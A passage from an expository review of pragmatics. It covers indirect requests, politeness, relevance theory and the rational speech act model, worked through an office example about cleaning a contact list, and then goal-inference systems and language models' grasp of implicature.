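More recent experiments by Ruytenbeek and colleagues (2017) come closer to testing that possibility. French speakers looked at a grid of coloured shapes and heard sentences such as "Can you move the red circle to the left of the yellow rectangle?" They could either click a yes or no button or move the shape. When they moved it, they did not look at the buttons, which suggests that they had not first considered answering the question. They were also more likely to take "Can you" as a request than "Is it possible to". Overall, though, literal answers outnumbered moves by two to one. Ruytenbeek points out that clicking a button was easier than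 moving a shape, and that nobody was really talking to the participants, so they had little reason to think the speaker was being polite.

Hearers may have to infer more from a hint, such as "It is very hot here", than from a request that begins with "Can you". In one study that Ruytenbeek reviews, people showed more activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other people's mental states when they took such remarks as requests than when they took them as statements. This fits the idea, but requests and statements may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with indirectness.

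Some linguists wanted to explain indirect requests without inference. Ruytenbeek, in *Indirect Speech Acts*, describes Jerrold Sadock's proposal that "Can you close the window?" is ambiguous between a question and a request. Sadock's evidence was that the sentence can only be a request when "please" comes before the main verb, as in "Can you please close the window?" The proposal works fairly well for "can" and "will", but Ruytenbeek doubts that it extends to other forms. "It's cold in here" can be used to ask someone to close a window, but it would be strange to call that request a second meaning of the sentence.

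Clark, too, once favoured a version of the literal-first model, which he and Peter Lucy tentatively proposed in 1975, but he withdrew it in his 1979 paper. His example is a passenger who gets into a taxi and says "Will you take me to Grand Central Station?" The driver can guess the request from the station's name alone, but he still needs the other words, because she might have been asking whether this was Grand Central Station. Clark concludes that it makes little sense to say the driver computes either the literal or the indirect meaning first. In his view, hearers build both together from whatever information arrives.

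### Inferring the plan behind the words

On the inferential view, a hearer recognizes an indirect request by working out what the speaker is trying to achieve. Allen and Perrault described this process precisely enough to build it into a program that played a clerk at a station information booth. Given the question about the Windsor train, the program could infer that the traveller wanted to know whether the clerk knew the departure time, that she therefore wanted him to know it and tell her, and that she wanted to know it herself. At each stage, it used rules of thumb to choose among possible inferences. One rule made an interpretation less plausible if it meant the speaker was trying to bring about something she believed was already true.

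The program then looked for obstacles, meaning goals in the plan that the traveller could not easily achieve without help, and tried to remove them. The clerk might tell her the time because she intended him to infer that she wanted it, or because he thought it would be useful even though she had only asked a yes/no question. Allen and Perrault count only the first as a response to a request. If Ben corrects a donor's misspelt name while removing duplicates, he may be helping with the mailing, but the correction isn't part of what Ana asked for.

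Reasoning from plans can also lead a hearer to the wrong act. *Presequences and Indirection* (Schegloff, 1988) analyses a recording of a family about to have dinner. The mother has just said she wants to talk about where she is going that night, and her son Russ has shown that he already knows. She asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ replies "Who", and she says she doesn't know. Russ then says "Oh" and names two women who will probably be there, along with some of the teachers and the counsellors.

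On the standard account, the mother's question could be literal, asking whether Russ knows, or an indirect request for the names, which is what she turned out to want. Russ first took her words a third way, as the opening of an announcement like "Guess who's going", and said "Who" to let her continue. He wasn't admitting ignorance, because he could name several people a moment later. He realised that his mother was asking him only when she said that she didn't know.

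Schegloff gives a second case, from a telephone call. The caller asks a friend whether he knows where Leo is, and the friend says no and waits for news of Leo. When no news comes, the friend guesses that Leo is in Mexico, and only then realises that the caller is looking for Leo.

Schegloff concludes that speech act theory is wrong to analyse utterances in isolation, because people interpret each remark partly by what came just before it and what it seems to lead to. Two exchanges can't show how often this happens, especially since he drew them from a collection of misunderstandings that the speakers later corrected. But they show that people can understand a question as something other than a literal question or the usual indirect request. The preceding talk probably misled Russ, since his mother had just promised to tell the family something.

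### Why speakers are indirect

Ana might ask Ben whether he can edit a file even when she knows he can. The usual explanation is politeness. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the positive social value that people claim for themselves. It includes a wish to be free from imposition and a wish for approval. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, which builds on this idea, people are polite to the extent that they support another person's face or reduce a threat to it. A request threatens the hearer's freedom from imposition, and an indirect form gives him a way out, or at least seems to. Someone asked "Can you loan me $100?" can reply that he doesn't have that much at the moment, without openly refusing.

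Clark and Schunk (1980), in *Polite responses to polite requests*, tested whether the literal meaning of a request affects how polite it seems. They predicted that a request would seem more polite the more its literal meaning benefited the hearer. Thirty Stanford students rated requests for everyday information on a scale from 1 (very polite) to 7 (very impolite). The requests took 18 forms, divided into six groups. The "May I ask you" group, in which the speaker asks permission, averaged 2.16. "Would you mind" and a similar form averaged 3.04, the "Can you" group 3.85, and the "Will you" group 4.20. "Shouldn't you tell me", which implies that the hearer has neglected a duty, averaged 5.77. All of these requests are indirect, so indirectness alone does not make a request polite.

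Clark and Schunk also take the ratings as evidence that hearers compute the literal meaning as well as the request. If people treated "May I ask you" and "Shouldn't you tell me" as idioms for "tell me", it would be hard to see why the first sounds so much more polite than the second. Clark and Schunk acknowledge that people might instead have learned a degree of politeness for each phrase, but then it would be puzzling that these match the literal meanings so closely. Their argument is compatible with Gibbs's result, which concerns the order of the two meanings. It is weaker as evidence about ordinary conversation, because students filling in a rating sheet have time to think about wording that a busy shopkeeper might barely notice.

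Politeness also depends on who is speaking. Clark and Schunk remark that a general would sound odd asking a private, "May I ask you what time it is?" According to Ruytenbeek, very indirect requests can seem less polite because they make the hearer do too much work. Speakers still use such hints because they can later deny having asked for anything, and because a hint can express a complaint and a request at once.

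### Differences between communities

These habits vary from place to place. The best-known comparative work on requests is the project that Shoshana Blum-Kulka and colleagues published as a book in 1989. Researchers in this tradition rank requests by directness, from imperatives through forms like "Can you" to hints. Blum-Kulka's scale has nine categories. To see which forms people prefer, researchers use recorded conversations, collections of texts, or tasks in which participants fill in what they would say in a given situation.

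Ruytenbeek lists studies of requests and other directives in languages including Korean, Nepali, Turkish, Luganda and Polish, but says the coverage is far from systematic. He is also wary of the directness scale, because researchers have rarely explained why one form counts as more direct than another, and Blum-Kulka based her ordering on people's ratings. A difference between two languages on this scale may therefore depend partly on how the researchers ordered the forms. Several studies, including work on Nepali and a comparison involving German, Polish and Russian, show that people do not always find conventional indirect requests more polite than direct ones. A visitor who assumes that bare imperatives are rude may therefore take offence at an ordinary request.

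Communities may also differ in how much they expect speakers to say. Elinor Keenan reported in 1976 that Malagasy speakers often withhold information their hearers want. Where this is normal, a hearer told that someone lives "somewhere in the South of France" cannot safely conclude that the speaker doesn't know the town. Ben's conclusion is open to the same doubt if he rules out X because Ana didn't mention deleting anyone.

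## Relevance theory's account of choosing a reading

Under Grice's maxims, Ben had three readings that all fit a cooperative speaker. In relevance theory, he chooses between them by considering each in the order they come to mind and stopping at the first that makes Ana's message worth his attention. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson set out the theory in a 1986 book, and *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) summarises a later version. Sperber and Wilson agree with Grice that utterances raise expectations which guide hearers to the speaker's meaning. But they replace the cooperative principle and the maxims with a single expectation of relevance, which they define technically.

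### Effect and effort

For Wilson and Sperber, a sight, a memory or an utterance is relevant to someone at a particular time if she can combine it with what she already believes to improve her picture of the world. They call this improvement a positive cognitive effect. She may become surer of a belief or give up a mistaken one, but the most important effect is a conclusion that requires both the new information and her old beliefs. For example, someone who sees her train arrive and knows the timetable can conclude that it is late. If it is half an hour late, she may have to reorganise her day, so the sight is more relevant to her than if it were one minute late.

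Other things being equal, an input is more relevant the greater its effects and the less effort it takes to process. Wilson and Sperber imagine Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, asking her host what is for dinner. He could truthfully say "We are serving meat", "We are serving chicken", or "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46." The second answer is the most relevant because Mary can draw more conclusions from it than from the first, including that she can't eat the meal, and she gets the same information as from the third without doing a sum.

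### Two principles in place of the maxims

The cognitive principle of relevance is that human cognition tends to maximise relevance. According to Wilson and Sperber, evolution has favoured efficient minds, so people automatically notice what is likely to matter to them and recall what bears on it.

A speaker can exploit this tendency. By openly addressing Ben, Ana encourages him to think that her message deserves his attention. (The full definition of "openly" requires her intention to be mutually manifest, or roughly, evident to both of them as something evident to both.) The communicative principle is that every such act conveys a presumption of its own optimal relevance, which has two parts:

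- The utterance is relevant enough to be worth the hearer's effort.
- It is the most relevant one compatible with the speaker's abilities and preferences.

A host who happens to notice a guest's empty glass may conclude that she might like another drink. If she waves the glass at him, he can conclude that she would like one, because a weaker message would hardly be worth the gesture.

The second part explains many of the same inferences as Grice's maxim of quantity. If someone says "I've already written a third of the paper", her hearer can infer that she has written only a third, since she would have mentioned more. But the second part also allows for speakers who prefer to hold something back. On Grice's account, a speaker who says too little can implicate that she is unable to say more, but not that she is unwilling, because unwillingness would breach the cooperative principle. Wilson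 and Sperber can explain how a pointed silence communicates a refusal to answer, and how a prosecutor understands an evasive defendant, since even a deceptive speaker wants his audience to find his words worth their attention. If Ana avoids the word "duplicates" out of tact, her message can still be the most relevant one she is willing to send.

### Why Ben and the temporary worker stop at different readings

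The comprehension procedure has two steps:

1. Follow a path of least effort, testing interpretations in order of accessibility, that is, of how easily they come to mind.
2. Stop when an interpretation satisfies your expectations of relevance, or give up.

The first step is reasonable because Ana wants Ben to understand her, so she has reason to word her message so that the intended reading comes to mind first. The second is reasonable because there should never be two satisfactory readings. If there were, Ben would have to work out which one Ana meant, and she could have spared him that effort.

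The word "mailing" reminds Ben of the last one and the people who got two letters, so D is the first reading he tries. On this reading, he learns what he has to do, why it must happen by Friday and what it will prevent. That satisfies him, so he stops. He doesn't need to consider F or X, or ask why Ana didn't write "remove the duplicates".

The temporary worker has no memory of the complaints. When she opens the file, she immediately sees stray capitals and postcodes in the wrong column, but the repeated names are hundreds of rows apart, so F comes to mind first. It gives her a definite task that makes sense before a mailing, and on her first morning she may expect no more from an instruction, so she stops there. Wilson and Sperber note that effort is likely to be decisive when an utterance opens a conversation, because nothing earlier has raised a specific expectation about its effects.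 This describes her position better than Ben's, since he remembers the complaints and so knows what to expect.

If someone has sorted the file by surname, she may notice the repeated names as quickly as the stray capitals. Neither F nor D would then fully meet the presumption of optimal relevance, because Ana could have spared her the choice by adding a word or two. The procedure would select neither reading, so she would have a reason to ask.

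### What "clean up" covers

Grice's account left unclear whether D was part of what Ana said or only part of what she meant. Wilson and Sperber treat D as part of what she communicated explicitly. They call it an explicature, which is a proposition that a hearer recovers by decoding the words and then filling them out by inference. In their view, this filling out, or pragmatic enrichment, depends on expectations of relevance as much as implicatures do.

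In their example, Peter asks Mary whether John has repaid the money he owed her. She answers, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter expects the second sentence to explain why John hasn't paid, so he takes "bank" to mean a financial bank rather than a river bank. He also narrows the word to exclude institutions like the World Bank, since forgetting to go there wouldn't explain the unpaid debt, and he assumes that John meant to withdraw money rather than commit a robbery. If John usually gets his cash from a machine, Peter may widen "bank" to include cash machines. He makes these adjustments together, partly by working back from the explanation he expects.

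Ben can narrow "clean up" in the same way. He expects his work to spare people a second letter, which follows from his cleaning up the list only if that includes removing duplicates. Wilson and Sperber require an implicated conclusion to follow logically from the explicit content and the context, so on their account D belongs to the explicature, and the conclusion that nobody will get two letters is an implicature. Ana may also weakly implicate that Ben should fix any misspelt names he finds. An implicature is weak when the utterance suggests a range of similar conclusions but doesn't depend on any particular one, so Ben would be partly responsible for drawing this one.

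Wilson and Sperber cite work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou showing that the way people narrow words such as "bird" and "furniture" varies with the person and the situation. They conclude that hearers construct a sense for the occasion, so Ben could understand this sense of "clean up" the first time anyone used it, even without an office convention.

Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, go further and argue that hearers do not need a separate stage of working out the literal meaning. In their example, Lisa turns down supper by saying "I've eaten". Her answer explains the refusal only if she means that she has eaten supper that evening, and they think her hearer never has to consider the bare proposition that she has eaten something at some time. Gibbs's results on indirect requests fit this view but do not prove it.

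### Requests, advice and permission

Speakers also use imperatives to advise, as in "Take paracetamol", and to permit, as in "Go ahead. Marry her. But you'll regret it." *Mood and the Analysis of Imperative Sentences* (Jary and Kissine, 2019) describes Wilson and Sperber's 1988 account of these uses. A speaker who uses an imperative presents a state of affairs as potential, meaning that it could still come about, and as desirable to someone. The hearer has to infer who that is. The speaker is requesting or commanding if the state of affairs is desirable to her, and advising or permitting if it is desirable to the hearer.

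Ana's sentence could do any of these things. If Ben had complained that donors kept ringing him about double letters, "Clean up the contact list before Friday's mailing" would be advice. If he had asked whether he could spend Thursday on the list, she could use the same words to give permission. "Clean up" covers whatever serves Ana's purpose if the sentence is a request, but whatever serves Ben's if it is advice or permission.

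Desirability alone does not distinguish requests from commands, or advice from permission. Jary and Kissine propose that an imperative gives the hearer a reason to act, and that the kind of reason determines the kind of act. The imperative is a request if the reason is that the speaker wants the thing done, an order if it is that she has authority over the hearer in the matter, and advice if it is that she evidently believes he would benefit.

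They also object that nobody can use "Win the lottery" simply as a good wish, even though winning is possible and desirable. They trace the problem to the assumption that understanding an utterance only gives the hearer beliefs. Ben can infer further beliefs from these, but something else has to get him to open the file. They therefore connect imperatives with a kind of mental representation that leads to action and that only the person who is to act can have. Tom, reading Ana's message over Ben's shoulder, can come to believe that she is telling Ben to clean up the list, but only Ben can form the intention she is asking for. This seems to be a gap in the 1988 account, but filling it would not change how Ben arrives at D.

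### Can anyone measure effect and effort?

Relevance theory explains why Ben and the temporary worker stop where they do by making assumptions about what each thinks of first and how much each expects from the message. If Ben had chosen F, a relevance theorist could have said that the stray capitals were more accessible to him. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) criticizes Sperber and Wilson for not explaining how to compute effect and effort, and *Empirical Translation Process Research* (2023) also notes the lack of measures. Unger and Buschmeier have turned the theory into a probabilistic computer model, but the experimenter supplies the candidate interpretations and their order.

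Wilson and Sperber reply that their notion of relevance is comparative. People can often tell which of two inputs is more relevant, just as they can often tell which of two objects is heavier without weighing them. Researchers can also keep effort constant while varying effect, or the reverse.

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, applied relevance theory to a well-known reasoning puzzle. They showed 84 psychology students in Padua four cards reading 6, 4, E and A, and gave them the rule that every card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back. They asked which cards the students had to turn over to check the rule. The right answer is the 6 and the A, since only a 6 paired with a letter other than E would break the rule. People usually choose the 6 alone or the 6 and the E.

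To reduce effort, the researchers told some students that the machine printed only 4s and 6s on the front and only As and Es on the back, which made the combination that broke the rule easy to picture. To increase effect, they told some that the machine had been printing faulty cards and that an engineer had just repaired it, so that the rule now meant "no more faulty cards". The table shows the percentage of the 21 students in each condition who chose correctly.

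| | Faulty card easy to picture | Faulty card harder to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Machine repaired after a fault | 57 | 38 |
| No repair | 38 | 5 |

Both factors made a difference, as the theory predicts. However, Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, point out that the stories also changed how common 6s and Es would be. They use those probabilities to calculate how much a person can expect to learn from turning each card. They explain the results by this quantity and propose it as a measure of relevance for the puzzle. In one condition, though, the probabilities were inconsistent with their model, and they had to assume that students revised one of them. Their account therefore also involved some fitting after the fact.

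Other experiments tested whether speakers try to save their hearers effort, as the procedure assumes. *Testing the cognitive and communicative principles of relevance* (Van der Henst and Sperber, 2004) describes a study in which researchers asked people on a Paris campus for the time. A rounded time is easier for the hearer to take in, but someone with a digital watch has to make an extra effort to round it. By the researchers' estimate, 57% of people with digital watches rounded anyway. Some may have doubted that their watches were exact. But when the person asking held a watch and explained that it wasn't working properly, only 49% of people with analogue watches rounded, against 94% when he only asked the time. Many speakers therefore made the effort to be exact when the hearer could use an exact answer.

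Van der Henst and Sperber say that the theory would need many more experiments to come close to compelling confirmation. None of the experiments described here tested how people choose when a request could mean several different actions. Researchers could test this by asking office workers what comes to mind about a contact list, then checking whether the answers predict how those workers read a message like Ana's.

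*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies the same two notions to text that language models write, though not to how they read requests. In its example, a generated sentence lists six uses of algorithms before concluding that they raise questions about equity. Readers do a lot of work to reach a claim they already accept, and the paper treats this mismatch as measurable by computer. Such a measure would not show which reading of "clean up" comes to Ben first.

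### Misunderstanding

The procedure explains the temporary worker's mistake in the same way as Ben's success. It also fits Russ's reply of "Who" to his mother, since she had just promised news and he probably thought first of an announcement. A critic may suspect that the account doesn't explain any of these cases, because it would fit any outcome.

Wilson and Sperber accept that a hearer who follows the procedure can be wrong, but they hold that the first satisfactory interpretation is still the most plausible one and "the best a rational hearer can do". An account of comprehension should cover misunderstandings too, so the objection has force only if nobody can tell in advance whether to expect one. If someone can establish the order of accessibility independently, the theory predicts that hearers will go wrong when a reading the speaker did not intend comes to mind before the intended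 one and satisfies them. Ana worded her message for someone who remembered the last mailing, so it should mislead a person who doesn't.

Hearers can also guard against this. According to Wilson and Sperber, young children presumably expect an utterance to be as relevant as it should be, while competent adults can allow for a speaker who is mistaken about what the hearer will find relevant. If the temporary worker realises that Ana may have written the message with Ben in mind, she has a reason to look beyond F. But the procedure has no rule for when to be suspicious, and she has little reason to question a reading that already makes sense.

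## A probability model of reading a request

In relevance theory, Ben stops at the first reading that satisfies him, whereas in the rational speech act model he compares F, D and X and gives each a probability. Grice's idea was that a hearer considers why a cooperative speaker would choose these words. The psychologists Frank and Goodman (2012) turned that idea into a calculation in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*.

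### The three formulas

The calculation involves a speaker and two hearers, all idealised. The literal listener knows what the words mean but does not consider why the speaker chose them. The speaker chooses her words with this listener in mind. The pragmatic listener, who stands for a real hearer such as Ben, infers from the words what such a speaker probably wanted.

Frank and Goodman wrote their formulas for words that pick out objects. With readings in place of objects, *u* is an utterance and *m* is a reading. The literal listener follows this rule:

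L₀(m | u) = 1/|u| if u is true of m, and 0 if it is not

L₀(m | u) is the probability that the literal listener assigns to *m* after hearing *u*, and |u| is the number of readings that *u* is true of. An imperative isn't true or false, so "*u* is true of *m*" means that carrying out *m* would count as doing what *u* describes.

The speaker follows this one:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − C(u)])

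S₁(u | m) is the probability that a speaker who wants *m* will say *u*. log L₀(m | u) measures how informative *u* is, and it is highest when the literal listener would be certain of *m*. C(u) is a penalty for saying *u*, for instance because it is long. The number α is the speaker's rationality. At 0 she picks her words at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the best ones. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities, we compute the right-hand side for every utterance she could have used and divide each result by the total. If α is 1 and C(u) is 0 for every utterance, exp and log cancel out, and she uses each utterance in proportion to L₀(m | u).

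The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

L₁(m | u) = S₁(u | m) × P(m) / Σ [S₁(u | m′) × P(m′)]

L₁(m | u) is the probability he gives *m* after hearing *u*. P(m) is his prior, the probability he gave *m* beforehand. Σ means he adds up the bracketed product for every reading m′, which makes his probabilities sum to 1.

In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) matches the parts of the model to Grice's maxims. The literal listener rules out false utterances, as Quality does. The informative term roughly corresponds to Quantity, and the cost term covers part of Manner.

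### The contact list in numbers

Suppose that Ana could have sent only two messages. "Clean up the contact list" is true of F, D and X, while "Delete the inactive contacts" is true only of X. Rationality is set to 1 and the cost of each message to 0. *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) uses the same settings in the version it derives for their experiment.

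| | F | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, after "clean up" | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance that a speaker who wants this says "clean up" | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ben, if he starts with equal priors | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Ben, if he starts with priors of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.216 | 0.757 | 0.027 |

A speaker who wants F or D can only say "clean up". A speaker who wants X can say "clean up", which would lead the literal listener to X with probability 1/3, or "delete the inactive contacts", which would do so with probability 1. She chooses between them in proportion to those probabilities, so she says "clean up" a quarter of the time. With equal priors, Ben gives F, D and X weights of 1, 1 and 1/4, then divides each by their sum, 2.25, to get its probability.

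In the last row, he remembers the double mailing, so D is already the most likely reading before Ana writes. He multiplies each prior by the speaker's probability to get 0.2, 0.7 and 0.025, then divides each product by their sum, 0.925.

The implicature is the fall in the probability of X. When the priors are equal, that probability drops from a third to a ninth, because Ana could have mentioned deleting people and didn't. A speaker who wanted either D or F would have written the same thing, so only the shared context, which enters through the prior, separates them. A temporary worker who has noticed the stray capitals might start with 0.6 for F and 0.2 for each of the others, and would end with 0.71 for F after applying the same formulas to the same message.

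The model can also balance the two considerations about X that Horn's principles left in conflict. If the charity drops unresponsive contacts before nearly every mailing, Ben might start with a probability of 0.8 for X and 0.1 each for F and D. Ana's silence about deleting lowers X to 0.5, but X is still the most likely reading. Degen makes the same point about someone known to devour cookies. Hearing that he ate "some" of them makes it less likely that he ate them all, though that may still be the best guess. The model doesn't need to rank one principle above the other, because the answer depends on how strong each consideration is.

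### Choosing the alternatives and the priors

These results depend heavily on which other messages Ana could have sent. Applied to Ana, Davis's objection to Grice is that she could just as easily have written "remove the duplicates". If that becomes a third possible message, a speaker who wants D says "clean up" only a quarter of the time. Ben still has a prior of 0.7 for D from memory, but he now ends with 0.5 for F, 0.44 for D and 0.06 for X, so adding one message changes his answer. If "fix the formatting" is possible too, every reading has its own precise wording. The speaker then says "clean up" a quarter of the time whichever reading she wants, and Ben ends with the priors he started with.

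So the model does not answer Davis's objection by itself. In Degen's words, it "simply is not a theory of alternatives". She sees this as a potential advantage, because researchers can compare different sets of alternatives and keep the one that best predicts what people do. For the word "some", experiments favour including number words such as "two" and "three", which traditional accounts leave out. If Ana is avoiding the word "duplicates" out of tact, assigning a high cost to "remove the duplicates" makes a speaker who wants D more likely to say "clean up", so the probability of D rises again. But the modeller still has to choose how high to set that cost.

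Frank and Goodman knew of no way to calculate the priors in advance, so they asked a separate group of people which object a speaker probably had in mind when she used an unknown word. They describe the prior as capturing the speaker and listener's common knowledge, but nothing in the formula requires that knowledge to be shared. If only Ben knew of the complaints, he would still arrive at 0.757 for D.

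Models also differ over whether the literal listener uses the prior. If he does, Ben's final probabilities are 0.22, 0.77 and 0.01, so the choice makes little difference here.

The basic model also assumes that the speaker knows which reading she wants. Ana may not, if she is only passing on a trustee's complaint that the list is a mess. For such cases, Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* describes an extension in which the hearer infers what the speaker means and what kind of speaker she is at the same time. It also reports a study of statements like "Some of the letters had checks inside". A model that accounts for the speaker's knowledge correctly predicted that people would interpret these statements differently depending on whether the speaker had opened all the letters.

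### Do people calculate like this?

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person saw three objects that differed in features such as colour and shape, and split a bet between the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object the speaker meant without knowing the word, and their bets supplied the model's prior. A third group bet on the object after reading a word such as "blue".

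Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". The word fits two objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one. With equal priors, the model therefore gives the blue square 60% and the blue circle 40%. Across all the arrangements, its predictions correlated with the bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for listeners fell to 0.87 when the researchers left out cases in which the model predicted 0% or 100%.

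Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that most of the original items could not show whether listeners reason about speakers, which makes that evidence weaker than it looks. In about a third of the items, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, no amount of such reasoning could settle which object the speaker meant. Only about 17% were like the blue square example, where such reasoning picks out a single object.

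Sikos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,374 people and more kinds of arrangement. They compared the model with a simpler one in which listeners use only the literal meaning and the prior. The simpler model fitted listeners' choices slightly better, at 0.89 against 0.87. In the critical arrangements, listeners chose the object the full model favours 49% of the time after a colour word and 46% after a shape word, about the same as guessing between two objects. In a second experiment with similar pictures, they chose it 64% of the time after a colour word but still 45% after a shape word.

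The speakers followed the model's predictions much more closely. When one word was more informative than the other, they strongly preferred it. So these games provide good evidence for the speaker's formula, but little evidence that listeners use it.

Ben's choice of D would not help decide between the two models either. From the literal meaning and his memory alone, he would give D a probability of 0.7, and reasoning about Ana's choice of words raises this only to 0.757. A better test would vary whether Ana could easily have asked for inactive contacts to be deleted, and check whether Ben's belief in X changes.

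Listeners may also reason about speakers more with colleagues than they do in these games. Each participant read one word from a stranger, with no conversation and little at stake, whereas Ben has to edit a file that Ana will use on Friday.

The reasoning could go deeper, with Ana choosing her words for a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one, Ben allowing for that, and so on. According to Goodman and Frank, people have tended to perform at chance in games that require these extra steps, though a later study found some evidence of deeper reasoning in about 15% of participants. A model in which everyone reasons several steps ahead would therefore include more reasoning than most hearers seem to do.

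Goodman and Frank offer the model at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which means it describes the problem a hearer solves but not how he solves it. They do not claim that Ben multiplies probabilities in his head. He could reach D just by remembering the complaints. Even a very good fit to people's judgments would not rule that out, since different processes can lead to the same answers.

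### From words to actions

The object games involve single words, but requests often have several steps. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) applied the same reasoning to route directions and similar tasks. One trained program proposed sequences of actions that might fit an instruction, and another scored how likely a speaker would be to describe each sequence in those words. The first program alone went too far when told to "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". With the second program added, the system stopped earlier, because a speaker who wanted the longer route would probably have said "go to the sofa". Adding the second program improved accuracy at following instructions in most of the tasks, by up to 10%.

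A hearer can often also see what the speaker is doing. Suppose Ben saw Ana highlight three repeated names just before she wrote, and she would be ten times as likely to do this when she wanted D as when she wanted F or X. Even with equal priors, her action and her words together would raise the probability of D to 0.89.

Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS, combines the two kinds of evidence in this way. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built it around a model of how a person comes to act and speak:

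1. The person has a goal. CLIPS starts by treating every possible goal as equally likely.
2. She makes a joint plan for herself and the assistant, in which less costly actions are more likely.
3. She carries out her own part, and may mention a few important steps of the plan.
4. She puts those steps into words. A language model estimates how probable her exact words are, given the steps.

CLIPS then applies Bayes' rule to infer her goal and plan from what she did and said. It ignores its own past actions as evidence about her goal, because an assistant that had stood still might otherwise conclude that she wanted something that required no help. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals she might have.

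The researchers tested CLIPS in two simulated settings. In 30 puzzles, a person wanted one of four gems, and the assistant could help by fetching keys or unlocking doors. In one puzzle, she asks for "a red key" when several keys are red, and CLIPS infers which one she needs from where she is heading. Another 25 problems were household tasks. In one task, she lays three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each.

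They compared CLIPS with versions that used only her words or only her actions, and with systems that took her instruction literally. On the gem puzzles they also tried GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked 100 people to judge 15 puzzles each. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal and the correlation with people's average judgments about her goal and about how to help.

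| | True goal, gems | True goal, household | Match with people on the goal | Match with people on how to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| People | 0.67 | not tested | | |

CLIPS matched participants' average judgments more closely than the typical participant did. The typical participant's correlations with those averages were 0.85 for the goal and 0.87 for how to help. The literal systems gave no probabilities for goals, and their correlations on how to help were only 0.47 and 0.54 on the gem puzzles. Also on the gem puzzles, the other methods' plans were on average 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as those of CLIPS, excluding GPT-4V, whose plan length was not measured.

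The gains over words alone and actions alone are good evidence that combining the two helps when each is ambiguous, as in many of these problems. The GPT-4V result is now dated, and the comparison with people was uneven because GPT-4V received only the last frame of an animation that people watched in full. The close match with people, like Frank and Goodman's correlations, is limited to their answers and doesn't show how they reached them.

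Someone also had to give CLIPS the list of possible goals. It evaluated every goal in turn, which was feasible with four gems or a dozen household tasks but, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, becomes infeasible when there are too many goals. CLIPS also couldn't ask clarifying questions.

### Later systems

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, also built a system that infers a person's goal as a separate step, before planning any actions. On a test set called HandMeThat, this worked better than going straight from instruction to action or prompting the largest available language models to reason step by step. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) places CLIPS in a wider programme of building "thought partners" that model the people they work with.

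A more recent system, described by Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, addresses both limitations of CLIPS. It is a kitchen robot that works without a fixed list of goals. A language model proposes goals that fit what the person has said and done, scores them, and adds or drops some after each new action. If someone asks for "a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, pasta becomes a more likely goal. The robot can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting.

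In cooking tasks where the robot was not given the possible dishes in advance, it made fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions, and fewer than an earlier dialogue-based method. With a similar system for Ana's request, a researcher would not need to list F, D and X. But the system's language model would have to generate D before any evidence could count in D's favour.

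## How well language models infer implied meaning

A system like the kitchen robot depends on how well its language model picks up what people imply. Two early tests of this date from 2022. Laura Ruis and colleagues showed models a yes/no question with an indirect answer, like the reply about the one o'clock class, and asked whether the answer meant yes or no. People were right about 86% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models did little better than guessing, although some trained to follow instructions did clearly better. Jennifer Hu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor and indirect requests. The largest models they tested usually chose the same answer as people, and when these models were wrong, they tended to choose the literal interpretation.

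Later models closed much of the gap. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 approached human accuracy on such tests with suitable tuning. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) gave the same 36 items to 20 people and two small models from 2024. Each item offered two interpretations of a remark, such as a student's comment that he has done "some" of his homework. People chose the intended interpretation 92% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 86% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 81%.

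These differences were not statistically significant, but 36 items are too few to rule out a real gap. The overall scores also don't show that Gemini was right on every item with a literal meaning but on only two thirds of those with an implied one. It missed the other third even though the models' instructions stated that speakers convey hidden meanings and that hearers should infer them.

### Right answers without the remark

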